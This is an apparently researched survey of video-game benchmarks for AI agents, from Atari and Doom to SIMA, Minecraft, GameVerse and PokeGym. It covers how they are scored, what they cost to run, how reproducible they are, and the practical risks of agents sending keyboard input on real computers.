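# Video games as tests of general AI agents: what the scores measure and where they mislead

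## What is a game benchmark, and how did games become tests of general ability?

A game benchmark is a fixed set of tasks inside one or more video games, along with rules for what a player may see and do and how its performance is scored. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare AI agents, which are AI systems that repeatedly observe a situation and choose actions in it. The game is the agent's environment, and one attempt at a task, from a set starting point to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode. The tasks range from steering a paddle in an old arcade game to finishing the story of a modern 3-D title. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, a survey of agent testing, note that game-playing agents have little practical value in themselves. Researchers have them play games to measure general capabilities such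 as planning and reasoning.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

At each step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a screen image, and chooses an action aₜ, such as a key press. The game computes what happens next and returns a new observation oₜ₊₁, often with a reward rₜ₊₁, a number that rates the step just taken. This repeats until the episode ends, and the agent's score is the sum of the rewards, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on to the last step.

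The state sₜ is the game's complete internal situation, including anything the observation leaves out. The game's rules determine the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A player who sees only the screen has to infer the rest of the state from what has happened so far. This setting is a partially observable Markov decision process.

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) reduced the loop to two commands. "Reset" puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag that marks whether the episode is over. The software deliberately included environments but no agents, so that anyone could connect an agent of any design. Its successor, *Gymnasium* (2024), keeps both commands, and "step" is the only way to move the simulation forward.

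*ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) turned the 1993 shooter Doom into a research tool. Its simplest scenario puts the agent in a rectangular room with one motionless monster by the opposite wall, and the agent can step left, step right or shoot. The agent gains 101 points for killing the monster and loses 5 for each missed shot and 1 for every action. The episode ends when the monster dies or after 300 frames. The penalties alone push a learning agent towards a quick, accurate shot. An agent that steps sideways four times and hits with its first shot scores 101 − 5 = 96. If it also misses once, it takes six actions and scores 101 − 6 − 5 = 90.

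### From a loop to a benchmark

To make a benchmark, designers have to choose an environment, a starting state, a task, an interface, a time limit, a success check and a way of combining the results into an aggregate score. The instruction "collect wood", a test item from SIMA, involves all of these choices. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, a Google DeepMind project to build an agent that follows written instructions in many 3-D games.

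The environment here is Valheim, a survival game set in a world of Norse myth. The researchers keep saved games from expert play, and a script starts Valheim, goes through its main menu and loads one of them as the starting state. The task is that saved game paired with the instruction. A scene can reveal what the agent is supposed to do. An agent that starts in front of a carrot, a knife and a cutting board may well cut the carrot without using the instruction, so testers should ideally try several different instructions from the same saved game.

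The interface is what the agent receives and how it may act. SIMA's agent receives the instruction and the picture on the screen, and it responds with keyboard and mouse. It cannot look up the nearest tree's position in the game's memory. If the first image shows a meadow with trees off to the left, the agent moves the mouse left until a trunk is in the middle of the view, holds down the key to walk forward until it reaches the tree, then hits the trunk and gathers what falls. Valheim keeps running while the agent computes, so if the agent is slow to decide, the game has already changed by the time it acts.

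If the agent wanders off, the episode ends at a time limit. SIMA's training concentrated on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. To check for success in Valheim, the researchers' software reads the text that the game prints on the screen when a player picks up a resource. Each episode scores 1 or 0, and the success rate is the share of 1s over many episodes. The SIMA evaluation had 1,485 distinct tasks in seven environments, so combining the results into a single figure also requires deciding how much each game should count. The researchers use these results for evaluation and never give them to the agent as a reward.

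Testers read text off the screen as a workaround, because Valheim is a commercial game made for human players and has no function for reporting whether the player has carried out an arbitrary instruction. Research environments, the simulated worlds that researchers build to test agents, are less rich than commercial games but allow stronger checks, because they can report their ground-truth state, the internal record of where things are and what has happened. In the SIMA team's research environments, a program can check directly whether the agent has lifted the green cube, and can fail the episode as soon as the agent touches the wrong object.

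Interfaces vary as much as environments do. Buddy, a game-testing agent in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), works mainly from the game's internal data, with optional screenshots. The news site Tom's Hardware reported in *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* that the agents did so by writing 2,783 programs. Playing Minecraft through code is a different task from playing it with a mouse.

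### From one game to many

For much of the history of AI, each game-playing program played only one game. A chess program cannot play draughts, and its strength is little evidence of ability beyond chess. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". Under that definition, success at a single game, however hard, shows ability in only one environment.

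In 2005, a Stanford University group launched a general game playing competition in which programs received the rules of an unfamiliar game and had to play from that description. The rules were written in a formal logical language, so the programs did not need visual perception.

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) gave agents the screen but not the rules. Their software, usually called ALE, wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 console with more than 500 games. The agent gets an image of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses among 18 joystick actions, and the reward is normally the change in the game's score. Bellemare and colleagues set three conditions for a test of general ability. The games must vary enough to support a claim of generality, each must be interesting enough to represent situations that come up in practice, and an independent party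 must have made them, so that researchers cannot shape the tasks to suit their own methods. Atari games met the third condition because their designers made them for paying customers.

Bellemare and colleagues followed the usual machine learning rule of not testing on the training material. They tuned their methods on five games, then tested them on fifty others drawn at random from 123 candidates. On each game, the agent started from scratch, learned for 5,000 episodes, and was then scored on 500 more without learning. Each episode lasted at most five minutes of play. An agent trained on Seaquest could play only Seaquest, so the experiment tested the learning method, and "general" meant that the same method also worked on other games.

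Learning agents had only moderate success. They beat simple baselines, such as random joystick movements, on 40 of 55 games, and no single method did well on all of them. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on unseen ones, which is the weakness the split between tuning and unseen games was meant to expose. Scores also depended heavily on what the agent was allowed to do. A search program that could save the emulator's state and try out moves in advance scored 290,700 on the game Asterix, while the best learning agent scored 987.

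ALE became famous through the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, a neural network that learned from the screen to estimate how much future reward each joystick action would bring. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, credit it as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of Atari games. They also found that evaluation had become less strict. Some groups chose their settings using the whole suite of games, and others tuned them for each game, which weakened the benchmark as a test of general ability. The emulator was also fully deterministic, so an agent could score highly by memorising one good sequence of moves. To address this, they introduced "sticky actions", which make the emulator occasionally repeat the previous action instead of taking the new one.

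*Unity* (Juliani, Berges and colleagues, 2018), a survey of simulators that was later updated, reports that an agent called Agent57 had passed human performance across the ALE games by 2020. This left the suite with little further use as a measure of final skill. Learning quickly remained an open problem, since Agent57 needed orders of magnitude more training time than a person on many of the games.

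### Why researchers moved to 3-D worlds

Bellemare and colleagues had proposed that once Atari became too easy, researchers should move to the Commodore 64, then the Nintendo, and eventually current consoles. By 2016 some researchers had skipped most of these steps. Kempka and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing Doom over Atari games. Atari games are two-dimensional and look nothing like the real world. They show the scene from outside, whereas a mobile robot sees it from where it stands. And the best learning agents already outperformed humans at them on average. In the same year, Beattie and colleagues built DeepMind Lab on the engine of Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooter.

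The biggest change is how much the agent can see. A screen of Breakout shows the paddle, the ball and every brick, though a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so Atari agents often received several frames at once. In a first-person game, most of the world is behind a wall or behind the player's back, and the agent has to explore, remember and find its way. One set of mazes in DeepMind Lab tests these skills directly. The layout never changes, but the goal moves with each new episode, and the best policy is to search for it once and then use knowledge of the maze to return to it quickly from anywhere.

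In 3D games, movement is continuous or nearly so. Instead of choosing among 18 joystick positions, the agent turns its view along two axes while it walks or jumps, and a small error in the angle makes an axe miss a tree. The appearance of objects also varies more. An Atari game typically draws an enemy as the same small picture wherever it stands, while a tree in Valheim changes size and outline as the player moves. Two of DeepMind Lab's laser-tag levels also give opponents random colours and textures at the start of each episode, so that an agent cannot learn to find them by colour.

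3-D games are not harder in every respect. Juliani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of complexity: sensory, physical, social, and the logic of the task itself. Go has plain visuals and essentially no physics, but it is hard because the number of possible continuations is enormous. 3-D worlds add sensory and physical complexity. In some DeepMind Lab levels, the agent just gathers apples and melons while avoiding lemons, which surely takes less planning than Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game that Bellemare and colleagues judged to be far beyond their methods.

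### Agents that learn from play, and models that already know a lot

Two kinds of agent take these tests today. One kind learns from gameplay. With reinforcement learning, the agent plays and adjusts itself to collect more rewards, as DQN did. With imitation learning, it trains on recordings of people playing and learns to predict their key presses and mouse movements from what was on the screen, as the first SIMA agent did. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes a recent agent trained on a much larger scale, with over 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games. Using pixels as input and a keyboard and mouse as controls, it finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a big-budget first-person game, in 23.7 hours.

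The other kind is a vision-language model, such as GPT or Gemini, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Such a model can't operate a game's controls directly, so it needs a harness, the software that supplies prompts, memory, tools and retries while it plays. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) describes the harness as an external layer that supports interaction across many separate calls to the model.

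Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) returned to the Atari games in *AtariBench*, using a deliberately plain harness. At each turn the harness gives the model the game's instructions, the current frame, the three most recent clips of play and the three latest clips that brought a reward. The model writes a short thought and then one to ten actions, which the harness carries out at ten per second. The harness treats an invalid answer as "do nothing" and freezes the game while the model computes. Fu and colleagues also ran agents that had each learned a single game by reinforcement learning, and these specialists ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. The general models are clearly behind in fast visual control, but each specialist is useless outside its own game, while the same general model attempted all twenty. The two models with the best average ranks, Gemini 3.1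 Pro and GPT-5.4, also date from early 2026. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, has completed the first-person puzzle game Portal, as Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

A score means little unless the harness is also reported, because the harness contributes to the result. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on its interactive benchmark "with our Standard harness", which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

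Some agents belong to both kinds. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) further trained a Gemini model on gameplay, mixed with non-game data to preserve its dialogue and reasoning abilities. Earlier agents that learned everything from scratch had mostly failed outside the settings they were trained in. A model that can already recognize a campfire or a pickaxe has an advantage in a new game world.

Testing that head start requires a new world, and a world can be more or less new to an agent. SIMA 2's tests always begin from saved games that were absent from its training data, but in a familiar game the menus, maps and items stay the same. A stricter test uses a held-out game, which researchers exclude entirely from the agent's game-playing training. The SIMA Team held out Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking village-building game that first went on sale in June 2024. They chose ASKA partly because it was recent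 enough to be unfamiliar to Gemini, SIMA 2's underlying model. SIMA 2 had never trained on playing Minecraft either, but Gemini was already familiar with that game's look and vocabulary.

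## Are games really cheap, safe and easy to measure?

The case for testing agents in games starts with the difficulty of testing them in the physical world. Abi Raad and colleagues write that if an agent crashes a spaceship in a video game, "we can just restart the game". A robot that drives off a loading dock may injure someone below, and its owners have to repair it. Robots are also expensive, collecting data with them is slow, and a laboratory can test them only in the few settings it can build or visit.

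Live websites raise similar problems. If an agent orders a sofa on a working shopping site, the order is real. The tester can't restore the site to its earlier state, and the shop may rearrange its pages before the next agent is tested.

Games seem to avoid all this. A tester can also repeat the same task many times, and the game often already keeps a score. Games vary widely too. In those the SIMA project selected, the player may dig for gold, fly between planets or headbutt things as a goat. People outside the experiment designed the games, which was one reason Bellemare and colleagues chose Atari games.

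Nearly all of this holds for Atari games. Much less of it holds for the big commercial 3-D games that recent agents play.

### What it costs to run a game

Simple games can run far faster than anyone could play them. Doom normally runs at 35 frames per second, but Kempka and colleagues ran ViZDoom at nearly 7,000 low-resolution frames per second on a single processor core, about 200 times normal speed. The Atari emulator in ALE can run at up to 6,000 frames per second instead of the usual 60. An agent that learns by trial and error needs a huge amount of play, and at these speeds a small research group can afford it.

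Modern commercial games usually can't be run faster than real time. Each copy also needs a GPU, the graphics processor that draws the scene, so Abi Raad and colleagues could not run the hundreds or thousands of copies common in reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* that the agent reads five screenshots a second and issues an action every 200 milliseconds, or 18,000 actions an hour. To match what one processor core does with Doom, a tester would need to run 200 copies of Cyberpunk 2077 at once.

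Running a finished agent has become much cheaper, though. Zou reports that Lumine 2 and the game run together on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 5090. But training the agent took 256 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, according to Faisal.

A fast environment also helps less when the agent is a large model, because running the model takes most of the time. Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026), a Japanese guide to the model, gives Lumine 2's average time per step as 136 milliseconds. Suppose a model of that speed played ViZDoom, with each step covering 200 milliseconds of game time. At full speed, Doom would produce the seven frames for each step in one millisecond, but the model would still need 136, so play would run at about 1.5 times normal speed instead of 200 times. The tester could still save money by running many copies of the game on cheap processors while one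 server computes the actions for all of them, but most of the bill would be for the model.

Short tasks can take longer to load than to play. A hundred ten-second episodes take about 17 minutes to play, but if each one needs a minute to load, loading adds 100 minutes. Abi Raad and colleagues found that loading a task was considerably slower and more costly in commercial games than in research environments. Checking the result can cost even more. Where the team had no automatic check, typically five people who knew the game well watched each recording.

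The time each episode takes limits how precise a score can be. If an agent succeeds with probability p and the tester runs n independent episodes, the standard error of the measured success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an agent that succeeds half the time, 100 episodes give a standard error of 5 percentage points, or a 95% margin of roughly 10 points either way. Halving that margin takes 400 episodes. Running that many is easy in ViZDoom, but even 100 attempts at the story of Cyberpunk 2077, at 23.7 hours each, would take one machine 99 days. It is therefore unsurprising that the published material on Lumine 2 gives completion times but, as Faisal notes, no success rates or retry counts for individual games.

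The SIMA researchers also tried simpler tests that don't require running the game. In one, they showed the agent a still image with an instruction such as "jump" and checked whether it pressed the right key. In another, they measured how much probability the agent gave to the actions people had taken in recordings it had not trained on. The still images gave a useful early signal but did not reliably predict success on longer tasks, and the probabilities were at best weakly related to performance beyond the most basic skills. Researchers therefore still have to run the agent in the game to measure how well it plays.

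### Starting again from the same point

Restarts are most useful when they restore exactly the same situation, which research environments can usually do. Commercial games have save files, but developers design them to let players continue later, not to reproduce every detail. Abi Raad and colleagues found it difficult to return an agent to exactly the same state. A save file may restore the player's position and belongings but not, for example, where each animal was walking. And because the game keeps running while the agent computes, a small delay can make the same decision take effect at a different moment.

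Online games are even harder to use as tests. Genshin Impact, a fantasy game, keeps each player's progress on its publisher's servers, so a tester cannot copy a save file and reload it for repeated runs. Lumine 2 began Genshin Impact from a fresh account, and it began World of Warcraft, where thousands of people share the same world, with a new character. Publishers also keep changing these games, so scores recorded months apart may not come from quite the same test.

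One solution is to rebuild the game. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Grand Theft Auto V, a crime game set in a large open city. The researchers watched walkthrough videos of 75 story missions and broke the missions into smaller tasks, such as driving to a destination or following a car. They rebuilt 103 of these tasks in a 3-D engine that runs in a web browser. Their version can run many tests in parallel, check the outcome from its internal state, and pause while the model computes.

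It can also produce new tasks on demand. A researcher might ask for driving routes of 200 to 500 metres with two to five turns. The generator picks values within those limits, rejects combinations that the city's streets can't provide, and saves the settings and the random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Another group can then repeat exactly the same task, and an agent that has memorised one route still has to handle new ones. The fully deterministic Atari emulator allowed exact repetition but didn't generate new tasks.

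But the copy differs from Grand Theft Auto V. Chen and colleagues kept the missions' goals and rules but adapted the layout to their own simpler city and scripted the other characters' behavior. They have some evidence that the copy resembles the original. After they trained a model on generated walking tasks, its success rate on tasks in the actual game rose from 15% to 23%. Still, a score in the copy is only indirect evidence of how well a model would play the original.

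### Which games researchers can use

Games vary widely, but a benchmark can only include the games its makers have access to. The SIMA project worked with partner developers, and *SIMA 2* says its commercial games were licensed specifically for training and evaluating the agent. A laboratory at Google can negotiate such agreements more easily than a university group. Anyone repeating the experiment needs the games as well as the agent. Lumine 2 is unusually open, since its makers released the model and 8,788 hours of gameplay data, but others still have to obtain the games to run it.

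The SIMA researchers also chose games by content. They avoided extreme violence, including in some games they considered scientifically interesting, and agreed with Google DeepMind's ethics and safety teams on "red-lines" that ruled out certain games. They were concerned about what an agent might learn. If the people in SIMA's training recordings shot bystanders, the agent would learn to do that too. It might also pick up stereotypes from the way a game portrays its characters.

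This is a good reason to keep such games out of the training data, but a weaker reason to keep them out of the tests, since an agent that is only being scored learns nothing from the game. The SIMA games do include some fighting, such as against the monsters in Valheim, but excluding the most violent games also removes many that require fast aiming, car chases and escapes from human-like opponents.

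Agents are still weak at some of these. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best configuration, GPT-6 Astra with the Codex coding harness, completed every walking and indoor task. But it succeeded in only 41% of attempts to intercept a moving target and 25% of attempts to evade pursuers, compared with 82% and 81% for people. With only 13 interception tasks and 16 evasion tasks, the exact figures could easily shift, but the gap is large. A benchmark made up mostly of gathering and building tasks would not show this gap.

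Researchers could test much of this without violence. The laser-tag levels in DeepMind Lab already involve chasing and aiming without any killing. A peaceful substitute is harder to find for testing whether an agent would refuse an instruction to hurt a bystander, or would treat such an instruction differently inside a game and outside one.

### When the agent controls a real computer

An agent that crashes a spaceship in a game harms nobody, but its key presses go through a real computer. Local Model Watch describes a warning about this in Lumine 2's model card, the document that developers publish alongside a model. Lumine 2 sends keyboard and mouse input through the operating system, and nothing confines that input to the game window.

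An operating system normally sends a key press to whichever window is active. If Cyberpunk 2077 crashes, or an update notice appears on top of it, an agent that keeps playing may try to click on a door in the game and accidentally click on the notice, the desktop or somebody's email instead.

The risk depends on the interface. An agent in ViZDoom's simplest scenario has only three actions, and no sequence of them will open a web browser. SIMA 2 can use 96 keyboard keys and the mouse. *Lumine* (2025) describes an earlier agent whose prompt allows up to four keys at once, including Tab, Shift and the function keys, which is enough for many of the shortcuts in other programs. Researchers like this kind of interface because it lets one agent play almost any game, but it also lets the agent operate almost any other program.

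The model card recommends running Lumine 2 on a dedicated machine or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with no personal data. It also tells users to supervise the agent, which they can stop at any time with Ctrl+F12. Isolation is surely the more important precaution, because the agent takes five actions a second, so a supervisor who needs two seconds to notice a problem and reach the keys lets ten more actions through. Watching the whole Cyberpunk 2077 run would also take about three eight-hour shifts.

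Google DeepMind isolated the first SIMA agent more thoroughly. The games ran on machines in a secure cloud environment, which streamed the picture to the agent's program elsewhere. A stray key press could disturb the machine that ran the game, but nobody kept private files there. The team also kept the agent in a closed environment. Anyone can download Lumine 2, so each user has to isolate it. It is cheap because it runs on a single gaming computer, but that also makes it tempting to use the one that holds the user's email, photographs and passwords.

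Running an agent on a separate computer does not contain every risk. An online game needs a network connection, and the game account may have a payment card attached. An agent that plays badly or cheats can also spoil the game for other players. The SIMA researchers stuck to single-player interactions. Lumine 2's model card forbids cheating in online matches and any use that breaks a game's terms of service, but it can't enforce either rule. Agents that play by writing programs, like the ones that beat Minecraft, need a further precaution, because a faulty program can delete files without using the mouse.

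Games are still less dangerous than robots. A tester can set up a game in an afternoon on a computer with nothing else on it, but can't isolate a robot that has to work among people in the same way. Some of that safety comes from isolating the computer rather than from the game itself.

### What a game's own score measures

Using a game's built-in score saves researchers work and keeps them from designing one that favours a particular agent. But the game's designers chose that score to make the game enjoyable, and it may have little to do with the ability the researchers want to measure.

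World of Warcraft gives every character a level, and Lumine 2 reached level 31 in 21 hours. The level goes up as the character gains experience from fights and quests, so it depends heavily on how long the agent plays. A clumsy agent with twice as much time might reach a higher level than a skilful one. In Wobbly Life, one of the SIMA games, the player does various jobs to earn money for a house. If a tester used the bank balance as the score, an agent that had mastered a single well-paid job could beat one that was competent at all of them, even though the second agent has more general ability.

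Many open-world games have no overall score. *SIMA 2* compares them to the physical world because an agent gets no clear reward from its surroundings in either. The game also may not record whether an agent has completed a single request, such as Abi Raad and colleagues' example "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot".

Researchers therefore write their own tasks and give up some of the independence that made games attractive. The SIMA researchers started from common English verbs and added others that came up during play and while they were testing their own agents. This is a sensible way to cover a wide range of skills, but it means that the agent's developers wrote the test, even though outside designers built the worlds. When researchers use an Atari score, outside designers have set the goal too, but the researchers have to accept whatever that goal measures.

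### Which games fit the argument

How much of the argument survives depends on the kind of game:

| Kind of game | Cost of many runs | Restart | Risk outside the game | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games and simple research environments | Very low, apart from the agent | Exact or nearly so | Very low with a few named actions | Built in, but often narrow |
| Missions rebuilt for research, as in GTAGym | Low once someone has built them | Repeatable from saved settings | Low, since software checks each action before running it | Automatic, for tasks the researchers chose |
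| Offline commercial games | High: a GPU for each copy, usually in real time | Approximate, from save files | Low on an isolated computer | Partial, and often dependent on human judges |
| Online commercial games | High, with accounts to manage as well | Often only with a new account or character | Other players, purchases and an open network connection | Levels and quests, which partly reflect time spent |

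The SIMA researchers used a subset of tasks in their research environments to get quick feedback while the agent was still training. They ran slower tests in commercial games to see how it handled worlds that weren't built for it.

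## Which 3-D and first-person benchmarks exist, and what do they ask of an agent?

The first 3-D benchmarks put an agent in a small room or a maze and tested one or two skills. Researchers then turned to Minecraft, where one goal can depend on a dozen smaller ones, and to collections of commercial games in which an agent follows written instructions. Many of the suites from 2025 and 2026 test general vision-language models that had no special training in the games. Scores from different suites are hard to compare, even when they are labelled as the same skill. For example, "navigation" can mean walking to a cube already in view, or taking off in an aeroplane and landing it somewhere else.

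### Rooms, mazes and simulated houses

ViZDoom's simplest scenario has one motionless monster and lasts less than nine seconds. It tests little besides aiming, since the agent has nothing to explore and almost nothing to remember. DeepMind Lab's fixed maze with a moving goal tests exploration and memory and requires hardly any aiming.

Both of these 2016 environments define a task through its rewards. The agent learns to shoot the monster without being told to, because shooting earns a reward. To set a different task, a researcher has to write a new reward and train the agent again.

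Later research environments use written instructions, so one agent can attempt many tasks in the same room. SIMA's Playhouse environment generates houses full of objects, where an agent may have to cook or paint. In Construction Lab, which Abi Raad and colleagues developed for SIMA, the agent joins blocks into ramps, bridges and moving contraptions. An instruction can be as exact as "attach a connector point to the top of the large block". In some tasks, the agent receives a new goal partway through, to test whether it switches. XLand, an earlier DeepMind environment, generates the games as well as the rooms.

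### Minecraft and long chains of steps

In Minecraft, the player digs up a world made of blocks, turns the materials into tools, and fights or avoids monsters. *GameHorizon Suite* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the game for the live part of its benchmark because most big-budget games give no access to their internal state.

Malmo (2016) first made Minecraft a common research platform. MineRL (2019) added recordings of people playing and a task that became well known, obtaining a diamond. The agent has to chop wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, and dig stone with the pickaxe. It uses the stone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. It then mines iron ore, smelts it, makes an iron pickaxe, and digs deep enough to find a diamond. It can't skip ahead because mining iron requires a stone pickaxe and mining diamond requires an iron one.

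Small error rates compound over a long sequence of steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and any failure ends the attempt, it succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of episodes. At 80% per step, the figure falls to about 11%. A Minecraft player can usually retry a failed step, so these figures are too low, but every retry uses up time. Four agents that play by writing programs have since beaten the whole game, so the diamond task is no longer the limit of what AI can do in Minecraft.

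MineDojo (2022), which runs on Malmo, replaced the single goal with written tasks. Abi Raad and colleagues count 1,581 of them in four categories: survival, harvesting, combat, and the "tech tree" (the order in which better tools become available). One task may be to harvest dirt and another to fight a spider, so the agent has to use the instruction. *SIMA 2* used 50 of these tasks, each run from 15 starting configurations, to test an agent that had never practised the game.

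The weakness of Minecraft benchmarks is that they cover only one game. MineDojo's 1,581 tasks all share the same blocky look and the same recipes, so they cover one world very thoroughly but give little evidence of how an agent would do in others. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to any benchmark confined to a single title or to simple mini-games.

### Following instructions across many games

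The SIMA project ran its tests in many worlds, and its 2024 portfolio included seven commercial games. Players build a factory on an alien planet in Satisfactory, dig for gold and gradually automate the mine in Hydroneer, carry out heists in buildings they can smash through in Teardown, and fly between planets to trade and gather materials in No Man's Sky. The others are Goat Simulator 3, Valheim and Wobbly Life. All seven show the world through the character's eyes or from just behind the shoulder.

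Abi Raad and colleagues scored the first SIMA agent on 1,485 tasks in seven environments, three of them research environments. The tasks fall into nine skill categories, including movement ("jump"), navigation ("go to your ship"), resource gathering ("get raspberries") and object management ("cut the potato"). Some instructions need much more knowledge than others. "Turn left" means the same in every game, but to compare the crafting costs of antimatter and antimatter housing, an agent must be able to navigate the menus of No Man's Sky.

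A low score in a category doesn't necessarily show which skill the agent lacks, because most tasks need several skills and the researchers put each task only in the category that represents it best. An agent that fails to craft an item may understand crafting but be unable to work the menu. Similarly, the task "look at a planet" may require the agent to steer a spaceship.

The first SIMA agent did better in two research environments, Playhouse and WorldLab (a simple world of sensors and doors), than in the commercial games, but it had trouble in Construction Lab, another research environment. Combat, tool use and building were among its weaker skills, which Abi Raad and colleagues connect with the need for precise actions and spatial understanding. Training on many games helped, and the agent scored on average 67% higher than agents that each trained on a single environment. A version that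 received no instructions did very badly, which is good evidence that the tasks depend on language and that an agent can't pass them by doing whatever the scene suggests.

SIMA 2 trained in ten environments, three built for research and seven commercial games. The new one was Space Engineers, in which an astronaut mines asteroids, welds together ships and flies with a jetpack that can move and turn in any direction. The test suite also grew, often with at least ten times as many software-checked tasks in commercial games. Many more tasks now come in sequences, where the agent must complete each instruction before getting the next and has to finish them all. In some tasks it also has to stop acting once it has finished. An agent would need both abilities to handle one request after another from a user.

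In the games it was trained on, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to the rate of experienced players. The gain was about the same whether software or humans judged success. Both agents took the new, harder tests, so the doubling is relative to SIMA 1's score on those, which is lower than its published 2024 score.

SIMA 2 improved unevenly. It nearly matched people at interacting with things and managing objects, but it remained weak at resource gathering and combat. Hunting a deer in Valheim shows why combat is hard. The player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer bolts, the chase requires split-second decisions and some luck. People did much better at combat without a time limit, so the limit accounts for part of the difficulty.

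These results depended on the extra game training. The researchers gave the same software-checked tasks to Gemini models without that training. Even after considerable work on the prompts, Gemini Flash-Lite, the type of model SIMA 2 is built on, succeeded in 3.2% of them, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. Those models date from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since completed Portal, so general models no longer need special training to make progress in a first-person game.

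### Whole games for general models

In VideoGameBench (2025), a model tries to complete old games by viewing the screen and operating the ordinary controls. *GameVerse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as ten two-dimensional games, although Chen and colleagues credit it with some 3-D interaction. Each model gets one run per game. According to Zhang and colleagues, models performed so poorly on this and similar suites of classic games that scores differed little between models. When every model fails at the start, the scores are also not much use for measuring progress.

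GameVerse, from March 2026, has a wider range of difficulty. Its 15 games run from Tic-Tac-Toe to Red Dead Redemption 2, a Western set in a large open world. Zhang and colleagues chose the games by whether they take place on a grid, in 2-D or in 3-D; whether they wait for the player; and whether they have one path or many. Only a few, including Red Dead Redemption 2, Genshin Impact and the racing game Forza Horizon 5, put the player inside a 3-D world.

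Of the seven models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when it played from screenshots with keyboard and mouse. Its average rank was 9.2, compared with 1.6 for expert players and 16.5 for random play. Its scores varied widely between games. It scored 90 out of 100 at Tic-Tac-Toe but only 3.2 at Forza Horizon 5 and 10 at Red Dead Redemption 2. People who had never played those last two games scored 73.9 and 58.4.

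All seven models scored exactly 14.3 in Genshin Impact, with no variation between attempts. The score is the percentage of story milestones reached, and 14.3% is one in seven, so every model seems to have got stuck at the same point. The scores therefore don't distinguish between the models. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what general models can do in December 2026.

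GameVerse was designed mainly to test learning. After a failed attempt, the model watches a recording of its own play and an expert's video of the same task, writes down what went wrong, and tries again with those notes in its prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 6.5 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini gained 1.6. In Red Dead Redemption 2, no model gained more than a few points, while the human newcomers' score rose from 58.4 to 83.1. A model may learn from the video that it should have turned earlier but still be unable to time the turn.

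### Trying the same task again

*PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated attempts at much shorter tasks. Its 114 tasks are set in Pokémon Legends: Z-A, a 3-D game that takes place in a busy city. They involve navigation, interaction and finding a target, and each lasts at most 360 steps. At every step the agent receives four pictures: the view ahead, the previous view, and views to the left and right. It responds with up to three commands, such as "MoveForward" or "PressA". These named commands don't require the fine mouse control that SIMA needed, so a PokeGym score depends more on how well the agent finds its way and decides what to do.

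Zhang and colleagues tested three models without any practice. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 37.19% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 18.60% and Qwen3.6-35B in 17.54%. Navigation was GPT-5.4's weakest category, at 31.11%. The researchers also counted how often an agent gave a movement command but didn't move, usually a sign that it was pushing against an obstacle. In navigation tasks this happened in about 18% of GPT-5.4's steps and 42% of Qwen's.

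The best system, GraphEvo, reached 60.18%. It also uses GPT-5.4, but goes through ten rounds of revision. After an attempt, a language model reviews what happened and proposes several new set-ups, each with a written strategy, a way of processing the pictures, and ready-made combinations of moves. A small neural network then predicts how well each set-up c would do. The system tries the one with the highest μ(c) + λσ(c), where μ is the predicted score, σ is the network's uncertainty about it, and λ sets how much uncertainty counts in a set-up's favour. This means it sometimes tries an unfamiliar idea even when a familiar one has a slightly higher predicted score. The result then improves the next predictions.

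GPT-5.4's 37% is its success rate on unfamiliar tasks, while GraphEvo's 60% measures how well the same model can do after practising the task it is tested on. The first figure is more useful for judging a robot that has to find its way around a new building, and the second for a warehouse robot that repeats the same route every day.

*OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tracked how models' play changed with practice. Four models each played ten rounds of two games, with five episodes per round, and could rewrite a short page of advice to themselves after each round. In LastStand, a survival game in which floor tiles fall away, the share of the episode that each model survived was 54 to 70 percentage points higher in its best round than at first. But two Claude models then lost much of that gain, falling by 40 to 52 points by their last round.

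In the second game, SharedFloor, two copies of a model must fill delivery orders together. Gains were tiny. GPT-5.5 improved by only 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, which may not reflect any learning. Its first five episodes had a standard deviation of 0.036, so a five-episode average has a standard error of about 0.016. Even if the model had learned nothing, the best of ten five-episode averages would beat the true average by roughly 0.025. The gains in LastStand are far too large to be explained by luck.

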